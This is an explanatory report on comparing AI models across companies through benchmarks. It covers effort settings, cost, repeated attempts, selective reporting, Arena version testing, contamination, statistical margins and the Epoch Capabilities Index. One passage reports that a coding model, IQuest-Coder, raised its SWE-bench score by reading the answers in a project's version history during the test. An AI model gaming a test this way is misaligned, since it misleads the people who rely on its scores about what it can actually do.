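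Setting two models to the same named effort level doesn't ensure that they use the same number of tokens. In an experiment on grading students' answers, *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found a model that used an average of 716 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 417 at high. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, confirmed that the GPT-5.6 models use medium effort if the customer doesn't choose, whereas Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default for Claude Fable 5. Leaving the setting blank for both would therefore run the two companies' models at different effort levels.

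### Choosing what to match

Each way of matching answers a different question.

| Hold equal | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Which model does more with a given length of work? | Tokens differ in text and computing |
| Dollars | Which model gives better results for the money? | Prices change and may not follow costs |
| Time | Which model gets more done before a deadline? | Speed depends on the service and how busy it is |
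| Nothing; use each model's best | What can each company's model do if cost hardly matters? | The best setting has to be found by testing |

An equal-dollar comparison should use the actual bill, because list prices can mislead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but running all the tasks cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2. The main reason for such reversals was that models used different numbers of reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million, while Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million on the same tasks.

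The comparison also needs a date. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10 today would cost $1 to $2 in a year.

A buyer can also divide the total bill by the number of correct answers. In Moon's test on 30 competition mathematics problems, with both models at their default settings, Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at about 21.6 cents per correct answer, and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at about 2.5 cents. A difference of two problems is too small to show that Fable 5 is more accurate, but the difference in cost is large. Fable 5 could still be the better purchase if a mistake is expensive.

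Time matters most when somebody is waiting for the result. Sun and colleagues valued a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. At that rate, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost of using GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench at every setting they compared. The delay would cost less for a user who does other work in the meantime. Sometimes the faster model also scores higher. In OpenAI's OSWorld results, GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in about half the time.

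Each model's best result is the most relevant for judging which company has the most capable public model, provided that the tester also reports the cost of reaching it. A low common budget could rank a model lower merely because it needs longer runs. A fair search for the best result gives every model the same opportunities, including the same number of attempts, and continues until larger budgets stop improving the scores. For tracking progress between generations, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. This would also show whether the ranking of two companies' models changes with the budget.

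Models do not always do best at the highest effort setting. Anthropic first reported that Claude Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business. Two days later, a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) changed this to high. Willison asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a drawing at all five settings and got the best one at xhigh. At max, the model used 128,000 tokens and returned no picture.

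### When only the highest setting is public

Published scores often come from a model's highest effort setting. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 at max effort, compared with 61 for both GPT-5.6 Sol at max and Grok 4.6 at high. Such a ranking is reasonable for comparing the best available results, but a customer can't use it to determine which model is better at medium effort or on a budget of a dollar per task.

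A comparison with unequal budgets can still show which model is ahead if the model with the smaller budget scores higher. Suppose company X's model scores 70% at its max setting, and company Y's scores 75% with fewer tokens and at a lower cost. Y's model is ahead on that test, because X's had the advantage of a larger budget. If Y's model had scored 65%, a reader couldn't tell whether it would overtake X's with an equal budget, and would need Y's result at a higher setting or X's at a lower one.

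If the company publishes neither, an outside tester can run a sample of the tasks at two or three settings and record the tokens, cost and time. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the effort setting as max and the output limit as 128,000 tokens, so another tester could at least use the same settings. Without such details, the score should be labelled "highest setting, budget unknown" and should not be used to make claims about value for money.

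Published sources often don't report the test-time budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources on the benchmarks they used and found that 69% gave no token limit, 56% did not give the number of runs per task, and 46% did not state how many answers the model could submit in a run.

### Single and repeated attempts

A result called "best of ten" or "pass@10" usually counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model has the same probability *p* of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is:

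1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 21% chance of solving each task on each attempt will solve about 90% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. A model that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest would get the same best-of-ten score. A best-of-ten score of 90% could therefore correspond to an average single-attempt score anywhere from about 21% to 90%. To find the single-attempt score, a reader would need to ask the company for the average over all ten attempts.

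The higher figure is useful if the user has a way to pick out the correct attempt. In programming or formal mathematics, automated tests or a proof checker may do this, and a user can then get the best-of-ten result by paying for ten attempts. If only the benchmark's answer key can identify the right answer, the user has ten answers and no way to choose between them. A company might instead let the model choose one of the ten. That gives a fair score for a single delivered answer, but the cost should include all ten attempts.

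A cheaper method is to try a task at low effort first and repeat it at high effort only if the result fails a reliable check. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench was 88.6% with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used its top setting, and that the cost was 17.4% lower. Part of the gain came from having two chances at the harder tasks. A tester comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with another company's model on this basis should give the other model a second attempt and the same check.

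## Selective reporting and prior exposure to the test

A company can run a benchmark correctly, give every model a fair budget and still mislead readers about who is ahead. It can leave out tests and rivals that make its model look weak, or test many versions and publish only the best result. The model's training data may have included the test questions. A high score can also come from training aimed at the test, or from a test that measures something narrower than its name suggests.

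### Choosing the tests and the rivals

A company usually sees its results before deciding which to publish. If two equally good models were tested on 20 benchmarks, each would score higher on about ten, so each company could publish only the benchmarks its model won, without changing any scores.

Selective reporting could make either of the two strongest public models appear to be ahead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench Science, which covers scientific research tasks, and on tests of 3D design and robotics. Fable 5.2 did better on CritPt v2, a physics test, and on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each company could therefore report only the three tests its model won, although Fable 5.2 came first on the full index.

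Model announcements from late 2026 share few tests. In September, OpenAI charted results on at least eight tests for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 in November, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) mentions at least six. In December, Amazon (2026) listed 12 for Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and office tasks. These 26 entries cover 21 different tests, only four of which appear more than once.

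| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Yes | – | Yes |
| AutomationBench | Yes | – | Yes, in a variant |
| Agents' Last Exam | Yes | Yes | – |

The count covers only the most prominent OpenAI results, so complete lists might overlap more. Companies also have innocent reasons to change tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles, which leaves later models almost no room to improve.

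The choice of rival models matters as much. Amazon's launch charts rank Ergo second on the coding test DeepSWE, second on AutomationBench-AA and fourth on Terminal-Bench Science. The charts leave out Fable 5.2, which appears in the full table further down the page and would move Ergo down one place on all three tests. The table has no Gemini 4 model, and it also leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which had come out two weeks earlier. Amazon also reports that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven of its coding tests, a comparison that excludes the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

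Three of the 12 tests are Amazon's own, and Ergo beat Kimi on all three. Kimi beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests. On AI SWE, one of Amazon's coding tests, Ergo scored 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%, but on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, Ergo scored 46.2% and Kimi 63.3%.

Amazon considers its own tests the most objective because it drew the tasks from its businesses and kept their data out of training. That is a good argument if public questions have leaked into rivals' training data. However, Amazon also chose the tasks and the marking scheme, and a model developed there may suit the way its engineers work. AI SWE does not favour Ergo over everyone, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%. Amazon also published the results that were bad for Ergo, so readers can see the disagreement.

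A reader can look for selective reporting by checking which tests a company has dropped since its last announcement and which obvious rivals it has left out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) includes a case where the missing results matter. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, two older tests that the leading developers in the comparison no longer report. On GPQA Diamond, which both sides report, it scored 78.7 against 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scored 11.2 against 64.7 for Claude Opus 5.

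Agarwal and Jain warn that a missing score can mean that the company never ran the test, ran it and kept the result private, or thought the test was irrelevant. A missing score is a reason to look for a third-party score, but it isn't evidence that the model did badly.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, vote between pairs of anonymous answers, and the site turns their votes into ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

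*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested several private versions of a model on Arena and published only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 by Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

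Picking the highest score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is usually a version that got lucky. Suppose every version has a true rating of 1200. After *v* votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a version's win rate is 0.5/√*v*. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating, σ, is about 347/√*v*, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

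Two such ratings differ by 2σ/√π on average, and the higher one is half that distance above their mean. The expected value of the higher rating is therefore:

1200 + σ/√π

For 10, 27 and 50 versions, the expected excess is about 1.54σ, 2.00σ and 2.25σ.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected best rating, 1,000 votes each | Expected best rating, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 |
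| 2 | 1206 | 1204 |
| 10 | 1217 | 1210 |
| 27 | 1222 | 1213 |
| 50 | 1225 | 1214 |

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, since the formula gives an average gap of 12 points after 1,000 votes. But a company that can discard the lower rating gains those four places from noise alone.

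The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. By the calculation above, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first result and 27 for the second. Luck in the voting produces a much smaller spread, so most of the simulated gain must come from versions that really are better. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

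A company can legitimately test several versions to find a better one if it then releases that version. Suppose the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the voting adds a standard error of 11 points. The highest-scoring of ten versions would score about 35 points above the average version, with about 27 points due to a real difference and 8 due to luck.

Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any developer test as many versions as Arena's system can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. But Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was available.

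The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let companies test several private versions and withdraw them. But if a company releases one, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. These new votes aren't inflated by the company's choice of a version that scored well in testing. If Arena combined 1,000 votes from a best-of-ten test with 2,000 new ones, the expected exaggeration would fall from 17 points to about 6, and using only the new votes would eliminate it.

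Meta had tested a different Llama 4 model from the one it released, so new votes would not have solved the problem. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. That rating was for an experimental version customised to please human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the leaderboard.

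Meta said that it had been experimenting. Yann LeCun later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. Repeating the test on the model that customers can use is the way to detect this. Arena now requires companies that want a score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

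### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because people copy published benchmark questions into papers, forums and code collections, and developers then gather that text from the web. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.2% of the benchmarks it reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, so even a new test can contain old questions.

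A model can also find answers during the test, as some did when evaluators left the internet connection open. IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion weights, beat much larger models on SWE-bench partly by reading the fixes in a project's version history, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A tester can prevent that by deleting the history, but it is much harder to remove an answer that the model learned in training.

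If a model can solve a share *p* of the questions unaided and remembers the answers to a share *r*, and the two are independent, its expected score is:

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 60% and *r* at 50%, the model scores 80%. A rival that can solve 70% and has seen none of the questions would score ten points lower, even though its ability is ten points higher. Testing both on new questions of the same kind and difficulty would show which model is better.

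Direct measurements of contamination are rare because most companies keep their training data secret. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* describes a study that found more than half of the test samples from several major benchmarks, including MMLU, in the training data of Meta's first Llama model. This figure is a rough upper limit on *r*, since a model doesn't memorise everything in its training data. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said accusations that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions were "simply not true". Outsiders can't check his denial without the training data.

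They can compare scores on public questions with scores on held-out ones, which the test's owner has kept private. Amazon's results allow this comparison for two coding tests.

| Model | DeepSWE (public) | AI SWE (held-out) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9% | 58.6% | −19.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75.2% | 78.7% | +3.5 |
| Ergo | 74.2% | 65.4% | −8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 85.3% | +14.0 |
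| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 80.8% | +9.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.5% | 44.3% | −25.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 55.3% | −13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.1% | 40.8% | −19.3 |

Kimi leads on the public test but trails the three newest closed models by at least 20 points on the held-out one. Contamination could cause that pattern, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, older closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, also do much worse on the held-out test. AI SWE may be harder for weaker models, or faulty tasks in DeepSWE may keep the strongest models from scoring much above 75%. The table gives a reason to distrust Kimi's lead, but doesn't establish that Kimi was trained on the questions.

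A cleaner experiment would use new questions that match the old ones in subject, format and difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite such an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which models did significantly worse on newly written questions. They conclude that contamination has probably contributed to rising scores on GSM8K. To compare companies, a tester should check whether scores drop more for one company's models than for the others, since a drop shared by every model may only mean the new questions are harder.

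### Training towards the test

A developer can fit a model to a test without seeing its questions. If researchers keep every technique that raises scores on a popular benchmark and drop those that don't, their methods gradually become specialised for that benchmark. Bean and colleagues regard this as a form of contamination too.

Singh and colleagues measured how training on material similar to the test affects a model's scores. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data, but varied the share that came from Arena conversations. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

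Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment is not evidence of a similar gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That makes ArenaHard a good guide to how existing models rank, but training aimed at it could raise a model's score there more than on Arena, so the size of the gain on Arena is uncertain.

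Access to this kind of data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, its operators also defended pre-release testing and the data it produces, writing that if these help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That is true for a buyer who wants answers that people like, but a buyer who wants correct tax calculations needs a different test.

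### What the test really measures

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam written for students without calculators, for example, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers, so the score wouldn't justify a claim about the model's mathematical ability in general.

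Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the test was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

The review covers papers up to 2024 and omits tests that companies released without a conference paper, so its percentages may not apply to the benchmarks in the latest announcements. The experts' judgments also varied, with agreement averaging 0.52 on 46 papers that two people reviewed, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that most benchmarks have at least one weakness.

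One way to check a test is to compare it with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper, explains that tests of the same ability should produce similar results (convergent validity). Tests should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). A safety benchmark can fail to do this. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one.

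Amazon's table groups three tests under "professional work", but their results converge poorly. Among the 13 models, Fable 5.2 ranks first on AutomationBench-AA, second on Briefcase-AA and tenth on GDPval-AA. The tests may measure different kinds of office work, or one may have a flaw. Either way, a company that reported only one of them could not fairly claim that its model was better or worse at professional work as a whole.

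People who make benchmarks accept some of this criticism. In a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, says that a model with a high GPQA Diamond score can probably answer other questions of that kind. That is a much narrower claim than saying the model can do a scientist's job. His colleague Tom Adamczewski argues that people will keep needing a quick way to compare new models, and that flawed benchmarks are better than none.

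### Who sees the questions and who pays

Keeping a test private is difficult when the model is closed. The tester has to send every question to the company's servers, so the company could save the questions after the first run and write answers to them. A contract can forbid this, but the tester can't easily check that the company complies. The European Commission can make a company switch off its logging, but most testers can't. Testers can avoid the problem with an open-weight model by running it offline.

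Arena gives companies access to questions as part of its normal operation. Developers that serve their own models can collect every prompt sent to those models, while those that rely on another company's servers may have to request a 20% share of the data involving their models. Arena also gives developers conversation data from tests of unreleased models to help improve those models.

Test makers may also depend on money from the companies they test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. OpenAI later put a 98% score on the benchmark's hardest tier near the top of its GPT-6 Astra announcement. The funding doesn't make that score false, but a reader judging it would want to know which questions and answers OpenAI had seen, and whether the model did equally well on questions OpenAI had not seen.

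### What safer test designs can repair

Private questions, questions written after a model's training and plans registered in advance each deal with different problems.

| Problem | Private questions | Questions newer than the model | Plan registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected tests or rivals | No | No | Yes, if every result is public |
| Best of many versions | Only if the tester limits attempts | Yes, if the company has already chosen its version | Yes, if the plan fixes the version |
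| Contamination | Yes, until the questions leak | Yes, for those exact questions | No |
| Training towards the test | Partly | Partly | No |
| A test that doesn't match its name | No | No | Only if reviewers catch it beforehand |

Keeping test questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. OpenAI and other researchers found the faulty graders in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro by examining the tasks and their tests. A compromise is to publish some examples, let independent reviewers see the rest and keep a reserve that no closed model has received.

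Testers who use questions' dates to rule out prior exposure need to know when the model's training ended, including any later updates. New questions can still resemble old ones, and there may be few of them. On 50 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is too large to distinguish two models with similar scores. Testers also have to remove older questions as newer models come out, which makes scores harder to compare over time.

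A useful plan would name the exact models, settings, tests and number of attempts before anyone sees the results, and commit the tester to publishing every result. Arena already does something similar for public models, since a company can't stop a test once it has begun. But a company could run the same tests privately and agree to a public plan only if it expected to win. To prevent this, an outside tester could choose the tests and write new questions after the company has released its model.

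## Deciding whether a lead is real and combining many tests

One model can outscore another by luck, even when both had the same settings and budget and neither had seen the questions. This is because a benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and a different selection would have produced different scores. A tester can calculate how large a gap luck could plausibly cause, then combine many benchmarks to get a steadier comparison than any one gives.

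### Sampling error

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so for a model that scores 80% the standard error is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

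The gap between two models' scores includes the error in both scores. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4.0 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 8 points. Two equally good models would score within about 8 points of each other 95% of the time.

Many published leads are smaller. In Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, only 2.5 points separated Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. You can't tell from the totals alone which of the three companies had the best model. A tester who had only the totals would need about 3,100 questions to confirm a 2-point lead between models scoring around 80%.

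A long leaderboard makes false leads more likely. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, we would still expect about two pairs to differ by more than the 95% margin.

### What repeated runs reduce

A model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so testers average several runs, usually 8 to 32 for a benchmark like GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. Averaging removes most of the luck in the answers, but the score still depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

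Suppose a model always solves 70% of the questions, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the other 20%. Its expected score is 80%.

| Runs averaged | Standard error on these 198 questions | Standard error for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 16 | 0.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 points |

Sixteen runs measure this model precisely on these 198 questions, but they add little to what a tester knows about its ability to answer other science questions, which is usually what a comparison between companies is about. Estimating that ability more precisely takes more questions. Repeating a run also doesn't correct for contamination or a badly chosen setting, because the same fault affects every run.

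### Comparing answers question by question

The 8-point margin is calculated as if the two models had taken separate tests. They usually answer the same questions, though, and both tend to fail the hardest ones. A tester can remove the effect of this shared difficulty by looking only at the questions where the models disagree.

Suppose model A answers 164 of the 198 questions correctly and model B answers 154, a lead of 5 points. Suppose also that they disagree on only 20 questions, of which A gets 15 right and B gets 5. If *a* is the number that only A got right and *b* the number that only B got right, the standard error of the gap is:

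√(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(20 − 100/198) / 198 ≈ 0.022

The 95% margin is now 4.4 points, so A's lead is larger than luck would normally produce. Another check is to treat each disagreement as a coin toss. Twenty fair tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time.

The same lead would be much less convincing if the models disagreed on 60 questions, with A right on 35 and B right on 25. The margin would then be 7.6 points, close to the original 8. Comparing question by question helps most when the models get mostly the same questions right and wrong.

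With repeated runs, the tester uses the difference between the two models' success rates on each question. Either way, the tester needs each model's result on every question. Ho and colleagues found that only the total score is available for many benchmarks, so an outsider often has to use the wider margin or run the test again.

### When the leading models all score near the top

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. In Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified results of September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 15, 18 and 19 of the 500 tasks. The 95% margin of error on the difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about 2.2 percentage points, nearly three times the 0.8-point gap between their scores.

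Yet on the same day, DeepSeek's model scored about 6 points below the other two on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's data. That gap equalled about five months of progress at the frontier. DeepSeek's model may have been as good as the others at repairing software and weaker elsewhere, but a test on which all three scored close to the maximum couldn't settle the question.

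Saturation hides differences because a large improvement in ability moves a score of 95% only slightly. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates the effect for a private set of the hardest FrontierMath problems. A score of 50% would determine a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4. The post warns that its curves are rough. It also assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, although sampling error shrinks near 100%. If sampling error were the only noise, the ECI estimate would be about 2.3 times less precise at 95% than at 50%, instead of 5 times.

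Faulty questions make the problem worse. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% has probably learned some of the wrong answers.

A small gap between high scores can still matter to a user, since going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures. Confirming such a gap from the models' total scores would take about 1,100 questions, all with reliable answer keys.

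Very hard tests have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. No single benchmark covers the whole range from early models to current ones, so comparing them requires combining tests.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

The ECI joins tests by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, in the same units. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues set out the formula in their *Rosetta Stone* paper:

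score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

*C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_*b* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. The ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles have a slope of 0.21, and the same rise takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty more sharply, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range of ECI scores.

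Two models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmark. As an invented example, suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 0.1.

1. Model C takes both tests and scores 73% on Easy and 27% on Hard. Reading the formula backwards, *C_m* = *D_b* + ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/α_*b*, where *s* is the score. C is therefore 10 points above Easy and 10 below Hard, which makes Hard 20 points more difficult.
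2. The starting point of the scale is a free choice. If Easy is at 140, C is at 150 and Hard is at 160.
3. Model A takes only Easy and scores 88%. That puts it 20 points above Easy, at 160.
4. Model B takes only Hard and scores 62%. That puts it 5 points above Hard, at 165.

B is 5 points ahead of A, although B's score was 26 percentage points lower. The formula also predicts that A would score 50% on Hard, but the fit uses only actual scores, not this prediction.

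The weak point is model C, the only link between the tests. If C were unusually bad at the subject of Hard and scored 20% there, Hard would appear to be at 164, and B's lead over A would grow to nearly 9 points. A reliable index needs many models that have taken several of the same tests.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of all possible combinations. A program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

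Missing scores can bias the result if companies withhold the bad ones. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which include bad results as well as good ones. Newly introduced tests are another weakness, because a benchmark's difficulty is uncertain and probably overestimated when few models have done well on it. These are also the tests that best separate the leading models.

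The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. In the paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the values so that these models score 130 and 150, which makes one of the paper's units about 24 points.

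### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the index but kept the same formula. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the change was meant to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allow direct comparisons between models.

The older method found one best set of values for capabilities and difficulties. In September, Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty from 500 bootstrap samples, which are datasets made by drawing at random from the original. The new method starts from a very wide range of possible values, then draws thousands of sets, favouring those that fit the scores well. A model's published ECI is its average across the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile of the draws to the 95th.

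Because each draw contains a value for every model, a tester can compare two models within each draw. If model A is ahead of model B in 3,800 of 4,000 draws, the probability that A is really ahead, given the method's assumptions, is 95%. Comparing the two models' published intervals is cruder because it ignores errors that move both values together. If Epoch AI has overestimated the difficulty of a hard test that both models took, both values are too high, but the gap between them may be about right.

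The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, under the assumption that noise is lower when the predicted score is near 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically miss a prediction of 50% by 5 points, they would typically miss a prediction of 95% by about 2 points.

In this method, no finite capability predicts a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes 100% to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised the index for depending on this choice. Under the formula, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 would, taken alone, put a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The figure would be 46 points if Epoch AI used 99%, and 92 points if it used 99.99%. A model's other scores limit the effect, but as more tests become saturated, more of the leading models' scores will be close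 to 100%.

### What a five-point lead amounts to

Bogaart and colleagues put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. The highest ECI had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead was worth:

5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

This figure needs a margin of error. In the September data, the 90% intervals of the top models extended about 3.2 points either way. If the intervals for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra were equally wide, and their errors were independent, the margin on the gap would be 3.2 × √2, or about 4.5 points. The true lead would then be between 0.5 and 9.5 points, or two weeks to eight months. Fable 5.2 was very probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

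The real margin of error may be narrower, because part of the uncertainty is shared. Epoch AI measures every model relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the intervals are wider for models whose scores are further from those two. In September, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, with an interval 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval 6.4 points wide. Two models far above GPT-5 probably share much of that error.

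The interval does not account for other errors. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the index understate the lead of closed models.

The lead was also short. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. It is fair to conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied in late November.

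Readers should take both scores from the same version of the index, because each new fit can change older models' scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, 3 fewer than the later figure. Subtracting that 166 from Fable 5.2's 174 would give a lead of 8 points, or nearly seven months. The same caution applies to Anthropic's internal version of the index.

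Refitting the scores can reverse the order of two models. In an earlier set of Epoch AI scores, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. By September 2026, their scores were 153.1 and 153.3. Neither gap was large compared with the models' intervals, so neither order was reliable.

The conversion into months is also weak because it assumes steady progress. Models without long reasoning had advanced by only about 6 points a year, and at that rate a 5-point lead would have equalled ten months of progress. The figure of 14 also predates the Bayesian revision. If the revision stretched the upper end of the scale, or if progress has sped up since, 5 points now equal less than four months.

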